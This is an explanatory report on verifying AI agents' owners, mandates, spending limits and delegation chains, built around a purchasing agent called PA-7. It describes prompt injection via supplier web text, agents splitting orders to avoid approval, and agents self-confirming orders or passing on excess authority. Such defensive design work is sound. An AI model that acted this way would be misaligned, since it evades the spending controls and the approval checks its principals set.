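| Registry entry | Somebody registered an agent with these details | Quote another agent's entry, or register under a false name |
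| Signed credential | A particular issuer linked this agent's key to this owner | Steal the key, deceive the issuer, or invent an issuer |
| Credential tied to a verified person or company | The same, and the issuer checked that the owner exists and agreed | Steal the key, forge documents, bribe an insider, or set up a shell company |

A self-declared name, such as the client name in an MCP request, hardly counts as a binding because nobody can verify it. It is still useful because it lets the supplier contact the makers of a malfunctioning agent that gave its real name.

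A registry entry is better, but it doesn't prove that a request came from the agent listed. The supplier may look up agent "PA-7" and correctly find that it belongs to the manufacturer's head of procurement, but the thief can look up the same entry and claim to be PA-7. The entry is also only as reliable as the registrar's checks. A registrar that accepts every application would let an impostor register a second agent in the manufacturer's name.

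With a signed credential, the thief has to produce a signature made with PA-7's private key. A thief who can't steal the key can instead set up an issuer with a name like "Manufacturer Procurement Services" and have it sign a new credential. That signature would be mathematically valid, so the supplier can reject the credential only if it has decided in advance whose signatures to accept. Engineers call such an accepted starting point a trust anchor. The OpenID Foundation group finds that current deployments often rely on unsigned descriptions of agents and manually maintained lists of accepted parties. It proposes OpenID Federation, a system for distributing trust anchors and signed descriptions, as one alternative. OpenID Federation is the foundation's own standard, but manual lists do get harder to maintain with each new customer.

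Signed tokens can also be easy to steal. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. NIST warns that companies often leave such tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, and the OpenID group has seen tokens with four-month lifetimes stored for agents to use. An extension to OAuth called DPoP (Demonstrated Proof of Possession) makes a copied token useless on its own, because the sender must also prove that it holds a matching private key. A thief who gets both the token and the key can still pass for the agent.

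The strongest credentials require the issuer to check the owner first. The issuer might look the manufacturer up in a company register and confirm that the head of procurement may act for it. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the identity sector*, reports that GLEIF, which oversees a global system of identifiers for companies, and the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, are among the organizations working on verifiable trust for agents. Verification shows that an owner exists, but not that the owner is honest. The thief could register a real shell company and get a valid credential for its agent. The supplier would notice that the shell company isn't the manufacturer, but a shop dealing with a new customer would have nothing to compare it with.

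A signed credential is probably enough for the purchasing agent. The manufacturer already signs contracts with its approved suppliers, so they can exchange keys at the same time, and each supplier knows which company it is dealing with. An agent that buys from any shop it finds online needs the stronger binding because the shop has no earlier relationship to rely on.

Less official work covers that second case. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains that the NIST project does not aim to identify external agents from untrusted sources or manage their access, though later stages may. Agreement is hard to reach even within one government. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the official Doug Cossa says that US agencies still lack a unified system for establishing agents' identities.

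### Three linked credentials

South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose a more detailed design in *Position*, where they argue that outsiders must be able to verify who delegated authority to an agent and how much. The lead author also wrote the OpenID Foundation whitepaper. The design extends OpenID Connect, a login system built on OAuth. In OpenID Connect, a service called an OpenID Provider checks a user's identity and issues an ID token, a credential with information about that user. A shop that receives the token can ask the provider to confirm it.

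South and colleagues add two more credentials, one for the agent and one for the delegation. In the purchasing example, the process would go like this:

1. The buyer logs in with the manufacturer's OpenID Provider, which issues an ID token for the buyer.
2. The user registers the agent with the same provider, and the agent gets an ID token of its own.
3. The buyer issues a delegation token, which authorizes this agent to carry out certain tasks for this buyer.
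4. The agent presents its credentials to the supplier, and the supplier checks them with the provider.

Separate credentials for the buyer, the agent and the delegation work better than a single one because each of the three can change without the others. The agent may work for six buyers, and one buyer may use several agents. The buyer's delegation ends on 31 March, while the agent may continue for years. If the buyer leaves in February, the manufacturer can end that buyer's login and delegation without registering the agent again.

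If the credentials weren't linked, separating them would let a dishonest agent present its own ID token with a delegation that the buyer had given to another agent. The delegation credential in the paper therefore includes the agent's unique identity, information about the user and the permissions, all protected from alteration by a signature. The supplier has to check that the names match, because checking each token separately would miss the switch.

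The agent's credential can also describe its abilities. South and colleagues give the example of a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal as a physician. The agent can't process a specialist's video in the patient's file, so it suggests a diagnosis from the text alone. If the credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have triggered a human review. The purchasing agent could have similar trouble with a part number that appears only in a scanned drawing, and a supplier that knew this might ask someone to confirm the size of the bearings. This works only if the person who registers the agent knows its weaknesses and discloses them.

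The design fits personal assistants better than company agents. South and colleagues describe the agent as owned, or driven, by the human who delegates to it, so they treat the principal and the owner as the same person. If the buyer registered the purchasing agent, the records would show the buyer as answerable for it. A fairly simple fix is for the head of procurement to register the agent and be named as owner in its ID token, while the buyer only issues the delegation.

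The paper also suggests that a vendor could register an agent automatically when a user creates one. That would be convenient, which matters if the alternative is sharing a password. But the register could then list owners who don't know about their agents. An extra screen where the owner accepts responsibility would add a few seconds.

South and colleagues note that prototypes so far concentrate on authentication and basic permissions and do little with agent identifiers. Developers have therefore tried identifiers least, although these are the part of the design that matters most for binding an agent to its owner.

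### Products, instances and sub-agents

"The agent" can refer to three different things in the purchasing example. The vendor sells a software product to, say, 300 companies. The manufacturer has an instance of that product with its own settings and permissions. To get quotes, the instance creates a sub-agent that may exist for less than a minute.

Technical standards are often vague about which of these they identify. Flanagan describes a joint session of the IETF's OAuth and WIMSE working groups where participants discussed the assumptions behind OAuth's client identifiers, which don't always distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. NIST's February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or temporary, and whether to tie it to hardware, software or an organization.

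An agent's owner should be bound to the instance, because the product has 300 owners and a sub-agent that lasts forty seconds is too short-lived for anyone to appoint a new one. Thornton (2026), in *NIST NCCoE Public Comment*, proposes much the same division, giving separate identities to the type of agent, the instance and the session, and attaching the owner to the instance. SpruceID also told NIST that an agent should have a lasting identity bound to an organization, and capabilities that expire quickly. Both companies sell identity technology, so they benefit if agents need more credentials, but a simpler scheme seems unlikely to work.

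It makes more sense to define an instance as one deployment with one owner, one operator and one purpose than to count each running copy as an instance. A cloud service may stop the purchasing agent after every task and restart it on another machine, or run fifty copies at once when demand is high. If each copy counted, the head of procurement would have fifty registrations to handle. Under the broader definition, the copies can use short-lived keys that the identity system issues under the instance's registration.

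It is harder to decide how much an instance can change and still be the same agent. The OpenID group observes that two agents with the same underlying model can behave very differently in different contexts, and that current systems have no standard way to represent this. An attacker could exploit this gap by reusing a trusted agent's identity where it doesn't belong. If the vendor replaces the model, the supplier may be dealing with a different buyer under the same identifier. Registering a new agent after every update would make its history hard to follow. A workable rule might be to keep the identifier, record each change of model or instructions with its date, and require a new registration when the operator or purpose changes. A change of owner would go through the handover described above.

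Each sub-agent should still have its own identifier and a signed reference to the instance that created it. The supplier can then see that the quote collector belongs to PA-7 and look up the owner. If the sub-agent borrows PA-7's credential, the manufacturer repeats the buyer's mistake with the password, and its records can't show which program placed an order. An outside company's agent that does some of the work is different because it has its own owner.

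The product's identity is worth including as well. If one version of the vendor's software starts ordering everything twice, suppliers will want to block that version without shutting out all the vendor's customers.

### Tracking people through their agents

Reliable identifiers for agents could also make it easier to track the people who use them. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline that sees this request learns much more than it would from a visit to its website. If the agent uses the same identifier at a clinic and a housing agency, anyone who can combine the records learns even more.

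Leaving out the user's name doesn't solve this. A random number works nearly as well for tracking if it is the same everywhere, and one purchase with a delivery address links it to a person.

One answer is to give the agent a different pseudonym at each service, so that an airline and a clinic see different identifiers and can't match them. The issuer keeps a protected record linking both to the owner and reveals the link only to a party entitled to it, such as a court or an arbitrator handling a dispute. Flanagan points out that a service can confirm that an agent is authorized to take an action without necessarily knowing who authorized it. In most cases the airline needs to know that somebody is accountable and that it can reach that person if something goes wrong.

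This protection has drawbacks. The issuer can link every pseudonym to its owner, which makes it an attractive target for thieves and a convenient one for government demands. If every service contacts the issuer to check a credential, the issuer can also see which services each agent uses, although having agents carry short-lived proofs would reduce this. Shops can no longer warn one another about a misbehaving agent, because it has a different name at each of them, so the issuer has to collect complaints and act on them. A shop with a €60 dispute may decide that applying to learn the owner's identity isn't worth the trouble. And if the issuer goes out of business without handing over its records, agents can no longer be traced to their owners through their pseudonyms.

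Pseudonyms also can't hide what is in the request. A request for a flight with an unusual medical requirement may be enough to identify the passenger, so the agent should disclose only what the booking needs.

Whether the drawbacks are acceptable depends on the owner. The manufacturer's suppliers already know its name, so it can identify itself openly and keep employees' names in its own register in case of a dispute. For someone whose agent books medical appointments, pseudonyms seem like the better default, even though they slow down complaints.

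### Agents that look like ordinary customers

Owner binding does not help with an agent that never identifies itself as an agent, such as one that browses the supplier's site in the buyer's session. This is already a practical concern in consumer shopping. In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, Birch (2026) tells merchants that they now have to ask who placed an order. According to Meta figures cited by Birch, 10 million people in the US downloaded the company's Muse agent in 40 days, shopping was its most common use, and purchases averaged more than $200.

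In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) assumes that services often won't be able to tell whether the customer or an agent is acting. Some agents sign their requests, but others use the customer's own browser or phone and may send the same cookies and device signals as the customer. Bot-detection software can sometimes indicate that a program is clicking, but it can't establish whether the customer asked it to. Loosemore advises services to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human performed the action.

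For an agent that declares itself, Know Your Agent has three checks:

1. The service verifies the digital signature of the agent's operator.
2. It checks that the person's permission covers this exact action and has not expired or been cancelled.
3. It applies its own limits, such as a spending cap, and asks the person for a fresh confirmation before anything unusual or irreversible.

If all three checks succeed, the service carries out the request and sends the person a receipt. Otherwise it refuses and gives a reason. The first check identifies whoever runs the software, which for the purchasing agent would be the vendor. The supplier would still need the owner binding to find the head of procurement.

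If an agent is undeclared, the service can rely only on controls on the action, and it has to apply them to everybody. For the 2:14 a.m. order, the supplier could send a receipt to the manufacturer's procurement office as well as to the buyer, and hold the goods until noon. The head of procurement would see an order that nobody had mentioned and cancel it. The supplier still wouldn't know whether a person or a program had placed the order, but the manufacturer wouldn't be stuck with €1,900 worth of bearings.

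The confirmation and the receipt have to go somewhere the agent can't reach. An agent that can read the buyer's email can also click the link in a confirmation message, and it might do so just to finish its task. A message to the buyer's phone or to a second person is safer. The supplier also can't ask the buyer to confirm every order, because people who get too many prompts stop reading them.

Loosemore is cautious about how urgent this is. Visits to US shops from generative AI services grew 4,700% in the year to July 2025, but from a tiny base, and most came from people researching products. Objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose 400% after a company began using AI to file them, but those objections still came from people. Birch's figures are more recent and concern actual purchases, so the case for preparing is stronger than it was in August. Loosemore focuses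 mainly on individual consumers but thinks much of the advice also applies between businesses.

The two halves of Know Your Agent partly conflict. An agent that declares itself has to produce a signature and a permission, while one that uses the buyer's login is treated as a customer. If declaring an agent only brings more checks, owners have good reason not to do it. NIST makes a similar point about consumers, who will keep sharing passwords unless the secure way is also easy. The supplier could offer declared agents a benefit, such as a higher cap or fewer confirmations for routine orders, and keep the lower cap and the noon delay for anyone who presents only a password.

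## Writing down what the agent may do

An owner binding lets a supplier find out who answers for PA-7, the manufacturer's purchasing agent, but not what PA-7 may buy. That information belongs in a mandate, the recorded statement of what an agent may do, for whom, within what limits and until when. PA-7's mandate could look like this:

```json
{
  "mandate": "PA-7/2027-Q1",
  "policy_version": "procurement rules, version 14",
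  "owner": "head of procurement",
  "principal": "buyer 3, procurement department",
  "agent": "PA-7",
  "purpose": "replace worn or broken parts on production machines",
  "actions": ["request_quote", "place_order"],
  "resources": {
    "suppliers": "approved list, version 31",
    "goods": "spare parts"
  },
  "limits": {
    "currency": "EUR",
    "includes": ["tax", "delivery"],
    "per_order": 2000,
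    "per_calendar_month": 20000,
    "counted_across": "all orders by PA-7"
  },
  "approval": {
    "can_lift": ["per_order"],
    "from": "a manager with approval rights"
  },
  "may_delegate": ["request_quote"],
  "valid_from": "2027-01-01T00:00:00+01:00",
  "expires": "2027-03-31T23:59:59+02:00"
}
```

Some of these fields are easy to get wrong. The policy version identifies the rules in force when the head of procurement issued the mandate. If the company lowers the limit to €1,500 in February, an auditor looking at a January order needs the older rules. The expiry includes a time zone because a supplier overseas might otherwise accept orders for several hours too long. PA-7 may take only the listed actions, so it can't change a delivery address or open a credit line. A manager's approval can lift the limit on a single order but not the monthly limit. Sub-agents may only collect quotes.

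Whoever sets the limits must also define what counts toward them. Dakota, a payments platform, includes its customers' fees, so a payment of 100 with a fee of 10 uses 110 of the limit. PA-7's mandate includes tax and delivery. It also counts all of the agent's orders together, because if six buyers each had a separate €20,000 allowance, they could spend €120,000 through one agent.

### Why a scope is not enough

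A token with the scope "orders.write" shows the supplier that PA-7 may place orders, but not the limits on amount (€2,000), product (spare parts) and date (31 March). If the supplier used narrower scopes, such as "orders.write.max2000", it would need a new one for each combination of amount, product and date.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a November 2026 survey by Zhou and Zhang, describes how this kind of loss happens. In its example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records the permission correctly but then issues a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service can correctly validate that credential and still deliver a different document to Bob.

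They express the requirement as a formula:

α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, here the mandate, and ⟦P⟧ is everything it permits. M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement the policy, and ℰ gives everything those controls would let through. The function α translates the results into the policy's terms, for example from "check out basket 4471" to "order €1,850 worth of bearings from Supplier B". The formula requires the controls to let through only what the policy permits. A system that relies on "orders.write" alone fails because it would let through a €50,000 order.

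### Rich Authorization Requests

OAuth has had a more expressive alternative to scopes since 2023. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, note that scopes can't express a permission such as transferring €45 to a particular merchant. Their extension adds a field called "authorization_details", which contains a list of structured objects. Each object has a type, which determines what other fields it may have.

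The supplier could define a type called "spare-parts-order" with fields for the maximum total, the end date and the mandate's number. Its authorization server would show these details to the buyer and, if the buyer agreed, issue a token tied to them. The ordering system would then check each order against them. The manufacturer's software should fill in the request from the mandate, because if PA-7 writes its own request, it can ask for €5,000 and a busy buyer may agree.

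The server must reject any type or field it doesn't recognize. If the manufacturer includes a monthly limit that the supplier's server doesn't recognize, PA-7 gets an error instead of a token without the limit.

A developer can still grant too much by accident. When an object lists several actions and several locations, it grants every action at every location. The manufacturer might want PA-7 to request quotes from a supplier's spare-parts and machinery catalogs but order only from the spare-parts catalog. If it puts both actions and both catalogs in one object, PA-7 can also order a machine. The manufacturer needs two objects, one allowing quotes from both catalogs and one allowing orders from the spare-parts catalog.

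The larger problem is that each supplier can define its own types. Lodderstedt and colleagues provide no standard way to compare two sets of details, because "write" includes "read" at one service and not at another. General-purpose software therefore can't always determine whether a new request covers more than the old one. Zehavi (2026) adds that agents' developers have to learn about each service's types through separate agreements. Zehavi's Internet-Draft, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, would let software look up the types, but wouldn't make forty suppliers choose the same one.

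### How a policy engine evaluates an order

A policy engine is software that compares a request with a set of rules and returns a decision. The manufacturer could connect one to the gateway that PA-7's orders pass through:

1. PA-7 sends the gateway an order for €1,850 worth of bearings.
2. The gateway sends the engine a description of the request. The subject is PA-7, the action is placing an order for €1,850, and the resource is Supplier B's ordering system. The context includes the time and the €14,000 that PA-7 has already spent this month.
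3. The engine compares these facts with the mandate. Supplier B is on the approved list, €1,850 is under the order limit, the new monthly total would be €15,850, and the mandate hasn't expired.
4. The engine returns "true".
5. The gateway forwards the order to Supplier B.

*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardizes the messages in steps 2 and 4, so a company can replace its policy engine without rebuilding its gateway. The OpenID Foundation approved this interface, known as AuthZEN, in January 2026. If the engine's decision is "false", the gateway must block the request. The engine can attach a reason to its decision, or instructions such as asking the user to log in more securely.

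AuthZEN doesn't standardize the mandate. The policy language is outside its scope, so two engines could receive the same request and apply different rules. So is tracking earlier requests. Gazitt and colleagues point out that many engines store nothing between requests and expect the caller to supply the relevant facts. If the gateway reports this month's spending as zero, such an engine will approve an order that breaks the monthly limit.

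Sending several requests in one message can cause a similar error. AuthZEN treats the requests as independent and lets the engine evaluate them in parallel. If PA-7 has spent €18,000 and the gateway submits two more €1,800 orders together, the engine can check each order as if only €18,000 had been spent and approve both, bringing the total to €21,600.

The OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* page also lists a draft called COAZ, which would let developers specify how an incoming call in another protocol maps to AuthZEN's subject, action, resource and context. An MCP call to check out a basket could then reach the engine in a standard form, although somebody would still have to look up the price.

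### Splitting an order

Suppose a conveyor needs €9,000 worth of bearings. A single order would require approval, but PA-7 can instead place five orders of €1,800, each from an approved supplier and under the limit, and pass every check.

PA-7 doesn't have to be malicious to do this. Zhou and Zhang recommend that agents look first for a plan that fits their existing permissions and ask for more only if they can't find a good enough one. That is sensible in general, but placing five €1,800 orders fits PA-7's existing permissions and is faster than waiting for a manager's answer.

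The monthly limit doesn't help, because €9,000 is well below €20,000. The mandate needs another rule, such as "orders for the same repair within 30 days count as one order". Under that rule, the second €1,800 order would bring the total for the repair to €3,600, and the gateway would hold it for approval. The rule only works if the gateway can match each order to a repair.

### Keeping a running total

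The monthly limit caps the damage from many small orders. Eleven orders of €1,800 come to €19,800, and a twelfth would bring the total to €21,600, so the gateway should refuse it. But it can do this only if it has a reliable record of the first eleven.

The manufacturer should keep that record in a ledger attached to its gateway that PA-7 can't edit, and the head of procurement should answer for its accuracy. No supplier sees all the orders, and PA-7 shouldn't keep the record because if it misread an invoice or followed a malicious instruction, the record could be wrong too. The vendor could keep a second copy, but that copy would miss any order a buyer's other software placed under the same budget. Suppliers would also have to refuse orders from PA-7 that lack the gateway's signature, since PA-7 could otherwise bypass the gateway and the total would be too low.

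The ledger has to check and reserve money in a single step. If two orders arrive together when €2,000 remains, software that checks first and subtracts later can approve both, even if they total more than €2,000. Zhou and Zhang recommend reserving the amount before the purchase so no other order can use it. Dakota warns its customers that looking up the remaining budget doesn't reserve it, so another payment may use the money before theirs goes through.

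Timeouts make this harder. If Supplier B never confirms an €1,800 order for bearings, the order may or may not have gone through. Releasing the reserved money could allow an extra purchase, so it is safest to hold it until Supplier B reports what happened, although holding it indefinitely could block a necessary purchase. A supplier that checks for duplicate orders may still miss one, because an AI agent may react to the timeout by changing the quantity or trying another supplier.

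Replacing a mandate can also accidentally reset the spending total. Dakota recorded spending separately for each mandate, so a customer who cancelled one and created another gave the agent a fresh budget. It now lets customers issue a new version of the same mandate, and past spending counts towards the new limit. An agent that has spent 9,000 of 10,000 and gets a new limit of 20,000 has 11,000 left.

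Even a perfect ledger enforces only the limit the company wrote. PA-7 could place eleven €1,800 orders on 31 January and eleven more on 1 February, spending €39,600 in two days without breaking a calendar-month limit. A limit on spending in any 30-day period would prevent this.

### Signed payment mandates

Developers have worked out mandates in the most detail for payments. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, version 0.2 has two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers how it may pay and goes to the credential provider (the service that supplies the card or other means of payment), the payment network and the merchant's payment processor.

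If the buyer is away when PA-7 orders the bearings, the process goes like this:

1. PA-7 drafts an "open" version of each mandate, listing conditions such as acceptable part numbers, merchants and a maximum price.
2. The buyer reads the conditions on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without an AI model, and agrees to them, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface has the mandates signed. They contain PA-7's public key, so no other agent can use them.
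3. PA-7 fills a basket, and the supplier signs a statement of the items and the price.
4. PA-7 signs a "closed" version of each mandate for this basket. Each contains a hash of the supplier's statement, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the statement.
5. The credential provider checks the open and closed Payment Mandates and releases a payment token.
6. The supplier checks the open and closed Checkout Mandates, completes the sale and returns a signed receipt.

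If the buyer is present, the buyer approves the finished basket directly and PA-7 doesn't need open mandates.

The supplier can verify that a party it trusts signed the conditions, that PA-7's key signed this purchase, and that the basket is the one the supplier offered. It can also check that the merchant and the items meet the conditions. If its software doesn't recognize a condition, it must treat the check as failed. The supplier doesn't need to see the budget, which the credential provider checks.

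AP2 allows a trust model in which the agent's provider signs instead of the buyer, after obtaining the buyer's consent on the provider's own screen. The supplier then has to rely on the provider's word that the buyer agreed. Even a genuine signature from the buyer doesn't prove that the manufacturer allowed this buyer to spend the money.

AP2 covers about half of PA-7's mandate well:

| PA-7's mandate | Closest feature in AP2 0.2 |
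|---|---|
| Owner | None |
| Principal | The user who consents |
| Agent | The agent's public key |
| Purpose | None |
| Actions | Buying and paying only |
| Suppliers and goods | Lists of allowed merchants and items |
| €2,000 an order | Maximum payment amount |
| €20,000 a month | A total budget, with no monthly reset |
| Expiry | An expiry time |
| Right to delegate | Outside the specification |
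| Approval conditions | None, but the merchant or credential provider can ask the user to confirm |
| Policy version | None; AP2 records only the version of its own format |

The manufacturer could approximate the monthly limit with a new €20,000 mandate each month. Whoever evaluates an AP2 budget has to add up the earlier payments, so the credential provider would keep the running total. The total would not include anything PA-7 bought through a different provider or on invoice. AP2's list of items also can't be spread over several orders, so it suits a shopper who wants one pair of shoes when the price drops better than a department that orders parts all year.

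Unclear units in AP2's format could let an agent overspend. AP2 defines the maximum payment in cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50. It states no unit for the budget, and the example, 1000.00, appears to be in whole dollars. If a developer writes PA-7's €20,000 budget in cents, as 2000000, and the credential provider reads the figure as euros, PA-7 could have a budget of €2 million.

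AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that an agent reads, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Yet it makes the shopping agent mainly responsible for not using one mandate for several overlapping purchases, while credential providers and networks "may" reject such purchases but don't have to. Ordinary code that controls the agent's key can enforce the rule, as AP2 suggests, but the supplier has no obvious way to check that this code exists. Requiring the credential provider to reject overlapping purchases would be safer.

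Companies must also be able to check a signed mandate months later, after several systems have reformatted it. UCP (2026), the Universal Commerce Protocol that AP2 works with, prescribes an exact way of writing out the data before signing it, because otherwise even a harmless change in layout would make the signature appear invalid.

Mastercard developed a related format, Verifiable Intent, with Google and has also contributed it to the FIDO Alliance. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 sets out how the parties define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent turns that consent into evidence that banks and merchants can check independently. Legal Context Protocol, a third-party guide, describes two layers. In the first, the card issuer signs a credential that links a customer to a card. In the second, the customer signs the agent's limits.

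Neither format is a finished FIDO standard. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* page lists the format as draft version 0.1. Andrew Shikiar, the alliance's chief executive, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the work ahead includes letting merchants verify an agent's authority and defining limits that auditors can check. A shop that adopts either format now should expect it to change.

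### Binding permissions to a declared purpose

All these limits leave out the reason for the purchase. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a filing to NIST, proposes tying an agent's permissions to a purpose that a person has declared. The proposal would link each agent to a real, unique person without revealing that person's identity, and the agent's authority would last only for the task.

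The main attraction of this approach is that it protects against prompt injection. If hidden text on a supplier's website instructs PA-7 to buy gift cards, PA-7 may try to obey, but the system refuses the order because it doesn't match the declared purpose. According to the filing, this approach has resisted injection almost perfectly on standard benchmarks.

That result is plausible for gift cards, but it is less reassuring about an attacker who gets PA-7 to buy overpriced bearings from another approved supplier, because the order still fits the purpose of replacing parts. Resistance to injection also doesn't show that the system interpreted the purpose correctly.

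Purposes written in plain language are often ambiguous. An example from an earlier version of AP2 contains the request "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size", with no merchant or product specified. It doesn't state the size, and people disagree about which shoes are cool. PA-7's purpose is also ambiguous, because "worn or broken parts" might or might not cover bearings that are merely noisy. A second AI model could decide, but it might decide differently tomorrow, and an attacker who can mislead PA-7 may be able to mislead that model too.

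Limits that a machine can check have the opposite weakness. Version 0.2 of AP2 can specify an exact product, a quantity and a maximum price, so the merchant and the credential provider can check an order against those limits without interpreting them. But PA-7 could order €1,900 worth of the right bearings for a conveyor that the factory will scrap next week, and the order would pass every check.

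A workable compromise is to link the purpose to a record that PA-7 can't create or change. The maintenance department could open a numbered repair job for each broken machine, with a list of parts that fit. The gateway would accept an order only if it included an open job number and a part from that job's list. This would block bearings of the wrong size and orders for a machine with no open job. The job number would also show that five €1,800 orders belong to the same repair. The rule depends on the department keeping its lists correct, and it wouldn't work for tasks such as "find me a nice hotel". For those, the plain-language purpose is still worth recording, mainly so that a person can judge the purchase afterwards.

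Zhou and Zhang similarly distinguish information that helps an agent choose within its permissions from information that changes those permissions. PA-7 may use a supplier's catalog to find the right part number. If the catalog page also lists a €5,000 limit for corporate customers, that should not change the mandate.

### What current methods enforce

Zhou and Zhang review research from 2024 to 2026 and sort it into four groups. Each group can enforce part of a mandate, but only under certain conditions:

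| Group | Example | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing policies | Conseca | Derives rules for a task from trusted context | The context deserving that trust |
| Identity and delegation | Bounded Agents | Tracks an agent's history, permissions and budget | Adequate restrictions, and decisions made one at a time |
| Checking actions | ToolFence | Checks where sensitive inputs come from and whether calls stay within budget | A correct account of what each tool does |
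| Controlling information | CaMeL | Tracks where data came from and checks it before a tool uses it | Correct rules for releasing data |

PA-7's ledger also requires decisions to be made one at a time. A manufacturer would probably need methods from several groups, and a limit could get lost between them even if each method worked correctly, as happened with Alice's summary.

The evidence for these methods is narrower than a mandate requires. Zhou and Zhang compare published designs but don't test them against one another. Among the benchmarks they discuss, AgentDojo measures whether agents finish their tasks and whether prompt injections succeed. ToolEmu uses a language model to simulate tools and look for possible failures. ToolPrivBench tests whether agents pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do.

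An agent can pass such a benchmark without using the dangerous permissions it holds. If PA-7 has an "orders.write" token and buys the correct bearings for €900, it passes, even though the same token would have allowed a €50,000 order. An ordinary run may also not include any timeouts or simultaneous orders. Zhou and Zhang therefore propose environments that deliberately introduce such problems and measure both what an agent did and what its permissions would have let it do.

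The manufacturer can run a small version of this itself. It could set the ledger to €18,000, submit two €1,800 orders at the same moment and check that only one goes through. It could then cut the connection before the supplier confirms that order, and check that the money stays reserved.

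## Passing authority to other agents and withdrawing it

PA-7's mandate lets it pass on only one of its powers, the right to request quotes. Suppose the buyer asks PA-7 for bearings, and PA-7 gives the search to a price-comparison agent that all the manufacturer's purchasing agents share. That agent contacts Supplier B's sales agent, which asks a distributor for the discount the manufacturer has negotiated. There are now three agents between the buyer and the distributor, and the distributor has to decide whether to show a confidential price to Supplier B's agent.

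### Recording the chain in a token

When PA-7 hands over the search, the agents could swap tokens under the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues:

1. PA-7 calls the price-comparison agent and includes a token meant for that agent.
2. The price-comparison agent sends this token to the authorization server as the "subject token", which identifies the party it wants to act for. It adds an "actor token" to identify itself.
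3. The server checks both tokens against its policy. The subject token can have a "may_act" field with the name of the party that may take over, so the server can turn away anyone else.
4. The server issues a new token that works at Supplier B and covers only quotes.

If every agent in the chain does the same, the token that reaches the distributor could include these fields:

```json
{
  "sub": "buyer-3",
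  "aud": "distributor-quotes",
  "scope": "request_quote",
  "act": {
    "sub": "supplier-b-sales-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "price-comparison-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "PA-7" }
    }
  }
}
```

The top-level "sub" (subject) is the buyer, for whom all the actors are acting. The outermost "act" (actor) is the agent making the request, and the nested ones are earlier actors, with the earliest nested deepest.

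Jones and colleagues call earlier actors in this history "informational only" and require the distributor to base its decision on the top-level fields and the current actor. Even if the distributor has heard that an attacker controls PA-7, seeing PA-7 in the history isn't a reason to refuse the request under this rule. The manufacturer has to withdraw the authority itself, so that the token stops working.

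The history may also be incomplete. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the token exchange standard has no common rules for preserving or checking the chain across several exchanges, so one server might keep PA-7 in the history and the next might drop it. Their Internet-Draft defines six ways to handle the chain, which differ partly in how much of it each party reveals.

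### Authority that can only shrink

Attenuation is the rule that authority may shrink but never grow as it passes down a delegation chain. If A₀ is the set of actions the buyer may take, A₁ the set PA-7 may take for the buyer, and so on to the last agent, then:

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Aₙ

Each party may do only what the party before it may do. Software has to apply this rule to all the conditions together. A token with a €500 limit and an expiry date of 30 June breaks the rule, even though it looks much weaker than PA-7's mandate, because it allows a €400 order in May, when PA-7 may no longer order anything.

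*Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a formula for calculating each agent's share:

S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

Here S(pᵢ) is the authority of the agent at step i, and ⊓ means whatever both sides allow. PA-7 may request quotes and place orders. If the price-comparison agent's role covers requesting quotes and reading product reviews, PA-7 can pass it only the right to request quotes. The surrounding infrastructure calculates this because an agent tricked by an attacker's instructions might pass on too much authority. The design also caps the length of the chain and the number of irreversible actions, and these caps can only go down along the chain.

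Attenuation doesn't stop an agent from misusing the authority it does get. An agent with permission to see the manufacturer's discount can still reveal it to a competitor.

### Two sub-agents and one budget

The subset test also doesn't protect a budget that several agents share. Suppose a new mandate lets sub-agents place orders, and PA-7 has €5,000 left for the month. It creates two sub-agents and gives each a token for the full €5,000. Both tokens pass the test, since neither exceeds what PA-7 has left, but together the sub-agents can spend €10,000.

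The subset test compares each sub-agent with its parent, whereas a budget requires adding the sub-agents together. If PA-7 has B left, keeps r for itself and gives b₁, b₂ and so on to its sub-agents, then:

r + b₁ + b₂ + … + bₖ ≤ B

One way to enforce this is to split the budget. In *Concordat* (2026), a system for structuring how agents work together, a parent agent's allowance falls by whatever it gives a sub-agent. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent could increase its own allowance by splitting it. In PA-7's case, giving a sub-agent minus €1,000 would have raised PA-7's €5,000 to €6,000. The next version fixed this.

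*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogs 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. Its remedy uses Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject a program that tries to spend the same budget twice. This check works only within one program, and any code that can call the function for creating budgets can create another.

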